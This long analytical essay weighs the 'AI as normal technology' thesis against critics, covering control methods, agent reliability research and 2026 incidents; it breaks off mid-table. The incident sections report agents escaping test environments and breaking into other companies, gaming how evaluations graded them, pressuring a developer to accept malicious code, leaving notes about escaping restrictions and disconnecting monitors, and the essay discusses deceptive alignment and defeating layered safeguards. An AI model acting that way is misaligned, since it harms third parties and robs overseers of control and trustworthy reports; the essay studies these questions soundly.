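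Branwen's essay has held up well as a forecast about products, since the strongest models of 2026 work as agents, though they did not develop quite as he described. Large language models gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is close to his idea of a tool. He later remarked on how well GPT-3 imitated agents after learning only in this way. Developers then turned such models into agents largely because customers wanted work done. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the same explanation.

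Branwen expects customers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He grants that law, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or stop their adoption in some areas, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Narayanan could accept all of this. He thinks unsupervised agents are considerably worse in high-stakes work, and he wants law to counter the pressure for adoption when they no longer are.

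*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, makes a weaker argument that does not depend on the market. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with her resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing she owns, so the best plan may include letting it act. She still has to approve the plan, so the danger depends on whether she can spot its flaws.

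### A new kind of mind

Some people go further and describe AI as a new kind of being. In a May 2026 lecture to an Oxford audience, which he published as *Import AI 458*, Clark said that nobody can treat AI as normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. He called AI "more grown than made" and spoke of "synthetic intelligences" whose actions would soon outnumber those of people. He also called it a tool, and said that continued success makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent".

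The idea that AI could be more than a tool is much older than today's models. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that a truly intelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* goes further, from behaviour to moral status. It takes the view that humanlike machine minds would be conscious persons and should have legal rights. Even if they were adopted slowly, they would not be normal, because they would be the first humanlike form of life that people had dealt with since the Neanderthals died out.

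Clark's evidence is mostly about what AI can do: test results, the large volume of code at Anthropic, and graphs that once took him weeks and now take minutes. This is strong evidence that AI can carry out multi-step tasks and some evidence that it pursues goals, but it has little bearing on whether events can go well or badly for an AI. A reader could accept all his observations and still think that Anthropic has built an extremely productive machine.

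### AI as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the choice between tool and agent. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price summarizes information about who wants a product and what it costs to make, so a buyer doesn't need to know any of it. A large model summarizes text and pictures in a similar way. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model was trained on.

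People find systems such as markets and states hard to think about, so they imagine them as characters with wants and intentions. Farrell and colleagues place chatbots in a line of invented characters that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

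This differs from the tool view because a tool has a user, and nobody operates a market the way an operator runs a crane. Markets and bureaucracies can ruin people without anyone intending it. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell describes them as monsters that have drives but no purposes, and that people have lived among for two centuries. If he is right, people can lose control to a system that has no goals, so proving that AI is not an agent would not prove that anyone controls it.

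The two views also lead to different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor often compare AI to electricity, while Farrell and colleagues expect its effects to be markedly different from those of electricity or steam. Farrell and colleagues ask what a model leaves out when it condenses what people know, and who gains from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi illustrate this with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. A few standard grades let buyers buy wheat without inspecting it. They also let grain elevator owners mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against something that looked like a technical standard.

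Their essay also raises the question of whose tool AI will be, which is awkward for the tool view. It quotes Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who looked forward to executives giving orders that millions of AI agents would carry out at once, without the distortion introduced by layers of staff. AI would then be a perfect tool under human control, but very few people would control it. Employees also help keep organisations accountable by delaying or refusing bad orders.

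Farrell and Shalizi doubt that it would work. Officials in the US Work Projects Administration had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and they could not calculate the right balance. Staff at every level settle such questions by adjusting to one another, and a system that maximises a score does not do this for them. Farrell and Shalizi also expect officials to manipulate whatever documents an AI uses to assess them, much as provincial officials in China have manipulated economic statistics.

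The weakest part of the social-technology view is its account of what models can do. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this, although they saw no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not become one. According to Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Farrell still saw AI in November 2026 more as a way to recombine existing knowledge than as an agent of open-ended discovery. That is hard to reconcile with the year's results in mathematics, unless "recombining" is broad enough to cover much of human discovery too. Knowing what a model is made of also doesn't settle how it behaves, because even a summary of human writing may pursue a goal when given a task and access to a computer.

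### AI as many services

As another alternative to the single powerful agent, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines a growing collection of AI services that together can do almost anything, including developing new services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The kind of agent people fear instead pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

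Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Scott Alexander agreed in his Slate Star Codex review of the report that a superintelligent Google Translate would still be just a translation app. Drexler attributes generality to the whole collection of AI services. The collection includes agents too, but he said in a 2018 EA Global talk that they "are not central, they are products."

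Drexler therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people can stay in charge, but for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is possible and rely on slow institutions. Drexler accepts superintelligent performance and even fast, self-reinforcing improvement in AI technology, but relies on engineers to divide up the work, limit each system to its task, and have other systems check the results.

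Drexler also replies directly to the economic argument. He accepts that competition may well force people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters. But he sees little incentive to give up strategic decisions, because they have higher stakes, allow more time and let people compare several pieces of advice. He adds that an AI can give good advice even if its developers haven't trained it to get that advice accepted. That would reduce the risk in a tool's plan to become an agent, though he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

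The AI industry has only partly developed as Drexler described. Customers now use a few general models for thousands of tasks, which looks less like a set of separate translators and designers than he might have hoped. But developers also assemble teams of AI agents with narrow roles, including some that check the others, which is closer to what he described. He always expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he warned that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

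### A company that an AI runs

Clark predicts that autonomous companies with revenues of tens of millions of dollars will exist by November 2027. He expects companies "run by AIs, possibly for AIs" to follow. Such a company would hire and fire people, and it wouldn't make sense to call its AI a tool.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan calls a future of such companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He says people who treat this future as inevitable and hope alignment will make it safe seem to be against safety.

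This is a good objection to the idea that alignment is enough. Suppose every large employer were an AI that faithfully did what its founders had asked. Workers would still have to bargain with employers that didn't share their situation, and the economy would no longer depend much on voters. The objection is weaker against a single small firm. An AI that ran a chain of vending machines would pose little threat to democracy, so the harm must depend on how many such companies there are and how large they grow. But if these companies come anyway, it will still matter a great deal whether they do what people want.

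Calling the outcome dystopian does not answer the prediction, because competition often produces results that nobody would choose. Narayanan also says that preventing such companies will take policy and politics and will be hard, which amounts to admitting that the pressure exists. Elsewhere he and Kapoor do dispute the prediction. They argue that markets will mostly favour human control because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes, but this argument gets weaker as AI improves.

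The pressure to remove people from a decision would depend on how much they slow it down. A company that had a person approve each bid for online advertisements would be far too slow, but human approval adds little delay to building a factory. If the board deliberates for a month and construction takes two years, removing the board saves one month in 25, or 4 percent. Considerations of speed therefore favour Drexler's forecast, in which AI runs operations and people choose the strategy.

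Keeping human managers slows a company down and also costs money. A company with revenue of $20 million that spends $2 million a year on managers could save a tenth of its revenue by replacing them with AI, if the AI made decisions about as well. That saving may be decisive for a small firm. People can also lose control of strategy without deciding to give it up, because a year of automated choices about prices, suppliers and staff leaves the board with fewer real options.

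Governments have more leverage over AI-run companies than over most uses of AI. A company can't own property, enforce a contract or open a bank account unless the law recognises it, and a state can refuse to recognise one without responsible human directors. Rival states might be more permissive, but the companies they registered would still want access to foreign customers. So Narayanan has some reason to put his hope in politics, though he has not shown that politics will succeed.

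The founders of an autonomous company could get around a ban on AI ownership by naming a human owner and a human director who approve whatever the AI proposes. The AI would then legally be their tool. To determine whether it was a tool in practice, a regulator would have to ask whether the director understands the main decisions, how often she has refused one, and whether the company could continue if she switched the AI off. Anyone who checks Clark's prediction in November 2027 will have to ask the same questions.

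## Misalignment as an engineering reliability problem

A director can switch off a company's AI only if the AI cannot prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers can ensure this with much the same methods they use for other complicated machines, even if nobody knows whether the system's goals are right. Their opponents expect those methods to fail once an AI is capable enough to find ways around them.

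### From capability to power to harm

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps, from capability to power and from power to harm. The risk is the chance that a system gains dangerous power, multiplied by the chance that a system with such power harms people. If those chances were one in ten and one in five, the risk would be one in fifty, and halving either chance would halve the risk.

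By this arithmetic, a society should work on both steps, but each camp concentrates on one. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI to substantially surpass people in every capacity, including economic and military ones. They think such a system will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. Anyone who accepts this will see little hope in withholding power from the system, and will conclude that either its developers must get its goals right or governments must stop them from building it.

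In their 2025 guide, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment is possible, "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. They credit alignment with making language models less harmful and biased, but they don't want it to be the main defence. A model that had to judge whether each request was dangerous would need a lot of personal information about the user, which would itself create a security risk.

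The multiplication doesn't account for how a system's goals may affect whether it gains power. A system that tries to gain access will find openings that a merely faulty one would miss. Most of the dispute about control is over how much this matters.

### Control without alignment

The methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay come mainly from cybersecurity and from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent can read invoices and pay suppliers on an approved list, but it can't add a supplier or open staff records. A *fail-safe* puts the system into a harmless state when something breaks, so the agent makes no payments if the list doesn't load. A *circuit breaker* stops all payments once the total for the hour passes a set limit.

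The company *audits* the agent before it starts work and every few months afterwards, by comparing a sample of payments with the contracts. It also *monitors* the agent while it works and refers unusual payments to a person. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for instance that the payment software can never pay the same invoice twice. The company could also hold each payment for a day, so that staff can reverse a mistake.

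The company can use these methods without knowing what the agent is trying to do. The same spending limit restricts an agent that is trying to steal and one that has misread a decimal point. But the methods have drawbacks even against ordinary faults. Tight permissions make an agent less useful. A proof covers only what its specification mentions, and nobody can write a complete specification of a sensible business decision.

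Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary adoption to filter out dangerous systems. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. They write that this would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", so no one would later put such a system in charge of anything important.

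A system that behaved well only during tests would pass through this filter. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, and leading models had already shown some signs of deception when the essay came out. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences outside the model.

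How much this helps depends on how good the detection is. Suppose one system in ten is deceptive, and an audit passes 99 percent of honest systems and 95 percent of deceptive ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a system is deceptive from 10 percent to only 9.6 percent. If inspecting the model's internals cut the share of deceptive systems that pass to 30 percent, a pass would lower the chance to about 3.3 percent. So deception may well be an engineering problem, but we can't infer from that how close engineers are to solving it.

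### What 70 percent accuracy leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton has tried to measure how dependable agents are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that most benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. Two agents with the same share can differ enormously:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% on 70 tasks, 0% on the other 30 | 70% on each of the 100 tasks |
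| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks it completes five times out of five | 70 | About 17 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

A company can give Agent A the 70 tasks it always completes and leave the rest to people, but it can't safely leave Agent B unsupervised on any task, because it may fail at any of them on any day. Outcome consistency, in the last row, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it has an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. With so few runs, luck makes an agent look more consistent than it is, and Agent B would score about 0.33 on average.

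Consistency is one of four dimensions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan calls two of the others calibration and operational safety, while the paper calls them predictability and safety.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Repeated runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, new data formats and tools that sometimes fail |
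| Calibration | Does it know when it has probably failed? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Operational safety | How bad are its failures? | A language model looks for broken rules and grades their severity |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but Narayanan said in his keynote that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

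The improvement was uneven. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke far fewer rules, and most of the violations were minor. But agents that could complete a task still often failed when they repeated it, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

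They keep operational safety out of the overall score because agents with very different failures can get the same safety score. An agent that does something disastrous, such as deleting a company's database, in 1 percent of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a minor rule in 4 percent of them.

This is good evidence for Narayanan's view that agents still need supervision in high-stakes work. It is weaker evidence about the future, because consistency can't stay low as accuracy approaches 100 percent. At 90 percent accuracy the lowest possible outcome consistency is 0.64, and at 99 percent it is 0.96. Companies have also released stronger models since the study, and the results cover two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software.

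A study of this size also could not rule out rare disasters. Each model did 130 ordinary runs of the customer-service tasks. If a model completed all of them without a severe failure, its true rate of severe failure could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a severe failure to show, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below one in 100,000. Even then, the result would apply to real use only if the agent behaved the same way there as in the tests.

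Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks and value alignment out of their study, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent." An agent that reliably sabotaged its user's work would score well on most of these measures. The study therefore helps a company decide how much to trust an agent that is trying to do what it was asked, but it can't show that misalignment is just another kind of unreliability.

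### When a fault works against the safeguards

Reliability engineering mostly deals with faults that don't change in response to safeguards. A worn brake pad, for example, is just as worn during an inspection as after it. If a system has three safeguards that each miss one dangerous case in ten, and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same case only once in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

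Now suppose that one case in twenty defeats every safeguard at once. Each safeguard still misses one case in ten overall, so it misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

That is about 5 percent, or fifty times the independent figure. More safeguards barely help:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if one case in twenty defeats them all |
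|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Engineers know that safeguards can share a cause of failure. A power cut, for example, can disable an alarm and its backup together, which is why hospitals have generators. Unlike a power cut, a capable AI system with a goal might search for the one case in twenty in which a safeguard fails.

The AI Futures Project makes this objection with an analogy to espionage. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that people know which of their tools, such as spam filters, they can trust. An intelligence agency can't assume that its staff are loyal, so besides securing its computers it tries to make sure that its employees are not enemy agents, which is a kind of alignment. Scott Alexander and his co-authors accept that control is an important part of safety while AI is close to human level, and in their scenario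 a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But they expect control to fail against a superintelligence.

The table leaves out an advantage of control, which is that a failed attempt can set off an alarm. How much this reduces the risk depends on how people respond. Suppose independent safeguards let through one attempt in a thousand. If staff stop the system for good at the first alarm, it gets a single attempt, and the risk is 0.1 percent. If they restart it unchanged after every alarm and it makes a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

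Groups of agents make independence harder to achieve. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that a group may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. This matters for the essay's suggestion that simple, reliable AI systems should oversee more capable ones, because an overseer that shares its training with the system it monitors may well share its blind spots.

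### Evidence of goal-directed and deceptive behaviour

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed. By "speculative" they meant that nobody yet knew whether the true risk was zero, but that research might settle it. Their example was the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They contrasted this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold.

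The AI Futures Project denies that the two cases differ so sharply. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. The team also recalls that in early 2020 some people thought a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. That is a fair warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is large. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition at least implies that observations should change people's minds, and more observations were available by late 2026.

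Incidents in 2026 added to the evidence that AI systems pursue goals within a task, sometimes past the limits their developers set. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments that year. According to Interruptrr's *When AI Escapes*, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which agents gained unauthorised access to other companies. Anderson describes another incident, in which Anthropic agents worked together to pressure a volunteer software developer into accepting malicious code. Simple incompetence could explain some other failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a database against instructions in 2025.

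Evidence of deception is thinner. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that one OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's restrictions. One source also described tests that ended with monitoring systems disconnected. If the reports are accurate, this behavior is hard to dismiss as random faults. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't connect them with the best-known incident of the year.

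There is little evidence so far of an AI system hiding a lasting goal of its own and waiting for a chance to act on it, which is what people who fear a takeover most expect. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the agents of 2026 were bad at hiding what they had done. This is only partly reassuring about those agents, because a system that concealed itself well would not appear in the record.

### The Hugging Face incident

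In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control, then spent six days investigating. According to Platformer, they published a 91-page report, and no law had required OpenAI to let them investigate. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so much of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from the company.

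Many commentators blame OpenAI's design and management. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, see no evidence that OpenAI couldn't have controlled the agents. They count 64 days between its first warning and the end of the last run:

| Date in 2026 | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team notices unapproved activity by agents and does not shut them down |
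| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert reveals a serious breach of an internal system, and OpenAI resumes the work after partial repairs |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models |
| 29 July | Staff find one last copy still running |

This is strong evidence of bad management. Safeguards detected the problem, but people repeatedly let the agents continue. In terms of the alarm calculation, OpenAI gave its agents many attempts when it could have given them one. It is also hard to call the agents' activity secret, since staff knew about some of it in May, though perhaps not how far it went. However, Nguyen and colleagues draw on a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Narayanan directs, so their analysis is not wholly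 independent of the thesis it supports.

Others reach similar conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach. She adds that talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) fears that such self-serving hype will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's motives are a reason to check its account, but they don't show what the agents were doing.

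Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* disagrees and calls the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of misalignment. People had predicted that training AI to succeed would produce systems that pursue success in ways their makers didn't intend. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them. Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) adds that OpenAI had been training a model to work with other agents and to persist when a task seemed impossible, and that some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible.

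The agents' behaviour towards people is the most troubling part of the record. An explanatory website, also called *The Hugging Face Incident*, summarises METR's findings on about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part in the attack. In at least 20 transcripts the agent questioned whether to join in the attack or other cheating, and in three it considered alerting people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of warning someone, the chance that none would was roughly one in 170,000. The agents shared a disposition, as one would expect from Anderson's point about correlated copies, so having more of them provided no extra protection.

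In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) objects to language such as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" in Patel's article. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but thinks the wording misleads readers. Marcus and Seth are right that agents can coordinate without being a civilization, but the misalignment reading requires only that systems pursue a result their developers did not want.

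The two readings can both be right about what caused the breach. Persistent agents would not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had contained them, and weak containment would have mattered much less if the agents had given up. Responsibility is a separate question, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite regardless of why the dog bit. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, uses "delegated discretion" to mean the freedom a company gives an agent to choose how to do a task. OpenAI can be fully responsible for granting that freedom even if training gave the agents bad aims.

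The readings make different predictions. If management was the main problem, careful organisations should be able to run much more capable agents without such incidents, whereas if misalignment was, the incidents should continue even where controls are good. The record is too short to decide, but one case is some evidence against the management reading. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that an agent breached the code-hosting site GitHub during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which he considers the foremost body of its kind. He still draws a lesson about control of the test environment, and praises the institute for changing its practice at once.

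The breach also fell short of the loss of control that people fear most. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off. The foundation also published an interpretation of the breach as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is almost inevitable in complex systems.

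### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their view

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security experts and the AI safety community. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but control of ever more capable agents "is not a solved problem". This is a retreat from the guide's claim a year earlier that control didn't seem particularly hard. They are now cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, but only if companies and governments invest in it.

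Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and evaluating a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how unevenly AI's abilities develop, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

The neglect of development is the most serious problem for the thesis, which traces AI's risks to deployment. OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test. Stretching "deployment" to include any use of a model, even by its developer, would mean the term no longer separated a slow public process from a fast private one. The paperclip argument's prediction of immediate shutdown and redesign also fares badly, since OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first warning to shut the research models down.

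Kapoor and Narayanan still think that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They call for research into better methods, for usable tools based on existing research, and for changes within companies so that staff adopt the tools. They reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify each danger and defend against it, and they consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own.

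This approach works well for dangers that people can list. The AI Futures Project worries about an opponent that finds something not on the list. Still, the two sides have moved closer. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that agents might soon give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity, and that this warrants urgent action even though nobody can be certain. This closely resembles the reasoning that Alexander and his co-authors recommended for speculative risks.

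Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that "rogue" behaviour became widely known, and provoked a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from able to cause serious harm. They see this as support for their expectation that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for society to respond. But early warnings help only if people act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the institute's 2025 exercises, which simulated a loss of control at an AI company, had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

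### Unsafe deployment as a choice

Narayanan responds to many disaster scenarios by arguing that someone would have to choose them, because people decide how to deploy AI. The Hugging Face case supports him in one respect, since OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation in May, June or early July.

It also exposes a weakness in the argument. OpenAI made the choice, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face and its users, who had no say in it. With dozens of developers, one bad decision is enough to release a dangerous system, however wisely the others behave. If each of 20 developers had an independent 5 percent chance of making such a decision in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 64 percent.

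In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation ends this sort of carelessness by making companies bear the consequences. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They say the same thing did not happen in social media because researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, whereas a crash is easy to trace to a car.

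AI agents may be closer to social media in this respect. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, and found out when OpenAI came forward. A less open company might have kept quiet. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, but liability restrains a company only if victims can trace the damage to it. So the policy also needs records that identify an agent's operator, and a duty to disclose incidents.

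Both camps could support such rules, along with standards for how companies respond to warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators as much access as employees have, and Singh argues that the public also needs to decide what companies must do with the findings. One standard could require a company to stop the work after an alert like the one on 27 June until someone outside the team has explained it. Each pause would delay research by a few days. The rule would work against both misaligned and faulty agents, as long as the agent can't prevent the alert.

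## Where the ideas came from

Most parts of the normal technology thesis resemble earlier work. Narayanan and Kapoor credit some of these sources in print. In other cases, an earlier writer made a similar argument, but the similarity does not show that Narayanan and Kapoor drew on it.

### Acknowledged influences

In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they adapted their framework from diffusion-of-innovations theory. They also credit recent writers such as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* they cite under the diagram that opens Part I of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

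Ding argues that whether a country overtakes others depends more on how widely its firms take up a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the newest industries, which is a common explanation. Wide adoption in turn depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools across many industries. This supports the view that a lead in AI methods is not yet an economic lead. It gives little support to the thesis on safety, because Ding compares national economies over decades, while an attacker needs only one working tool. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe also used electricity as a guide to AI's effects on armed forces, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

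The essay cites *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, for the point that AI will probably cause the same kinds of harm as earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology has enriched most people only when workers and citizens had enough power to claim a share. In the first decades of British industrialisation, for example, output per worker grew much faster than wages. If AI follows that pattern, its effects could be "normal" and still be bad for a generation of workers.

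Acemoglu has also studied how robots affect jobs, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) notes. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay use terms familiar from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo. In their "task model", a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some tasks, and "reinstatement" creates new ones for people. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and he uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at some skill.

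In a Jotwell review, Paul Ohm recommends reading Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, together with their later work. Both deal with prediction. The book discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best models did only slightly better than a very simple one. This result seems to be an early basis for the claim that forecasters are already near the irreducible error. But the contest predates today's models, and a child's school grades may be hard to predict for different reasons than an election.

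### Invention, diffusion and general-purpose technologies

In the first half of the twentieth century, the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation. He held that an invention has no economic effect until someone puts it into practice, and that innovation often needs no invention. But he used "innovation" more broadly than Narayanan and Kapoor do, to include opening a new market and reorganising an industry, so his term covered part of what they call adaptation.

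Schumpeter also expected innovators to be newcomers. He observed that stagecoach owners generally did not build the railways. If he was right, slow incumbents delay change only until new firms replace them.

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave diffusion theory its standard form in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He drew on a 1943 study of Iowa farmers and hybrid seed corn. The hybrid yielded about a fifth more than ordinary seed, but the average farmer took about nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it. The number of adopters typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly as people copy their neighbours, and slowly again once few people are left to adopt.

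Rogers called the first 2.5 percent of adopters innovators and the next 13.5 percent early adopters. He defined these shares from the bell curve, so they don't show how long a technology will take to spread. He also listed five properties that speed adoption: a clear advantage, a good fit with existing habits, simplicity, ease of trial, and visible results. A free chatbot is simple to start using and easy to try, and its user sees results at once. A system that approves bank loans does worse on most of the list. Rogers's theory therefore implies that some uses of AI will spread quickly and others slowly, but not that AI as a whole will take decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this by analysing high-stakes tasks separately.

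Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) summarises their three criteria: the technology is pervasive, keeps improving and spurs complementary innovation. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a chip maker gains when other firms invent uses for its chips, and those firms gain when the chips improve. Because neither side collects all the benefit it creates for the other, both invest too little and too late.

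This explanation for delay is unrelated to habit or bureaucracy, and it gives governments a reason to act. In his slides, Narayanan recommends public investment in the "complements of automation", such as training, open data and energy supply. That recommendation probably has the firmest basis in economic theory of anything in the thesis.

### How factories electrified

Narayanan's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. In a typical American factory before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned overhead metal shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

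At first, owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. A professor who visited a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 found a single motor driving 1,200 looms. Later, under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings without overhead shafts.

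| Year | Electric motors in US manufacturing |
|---|---|
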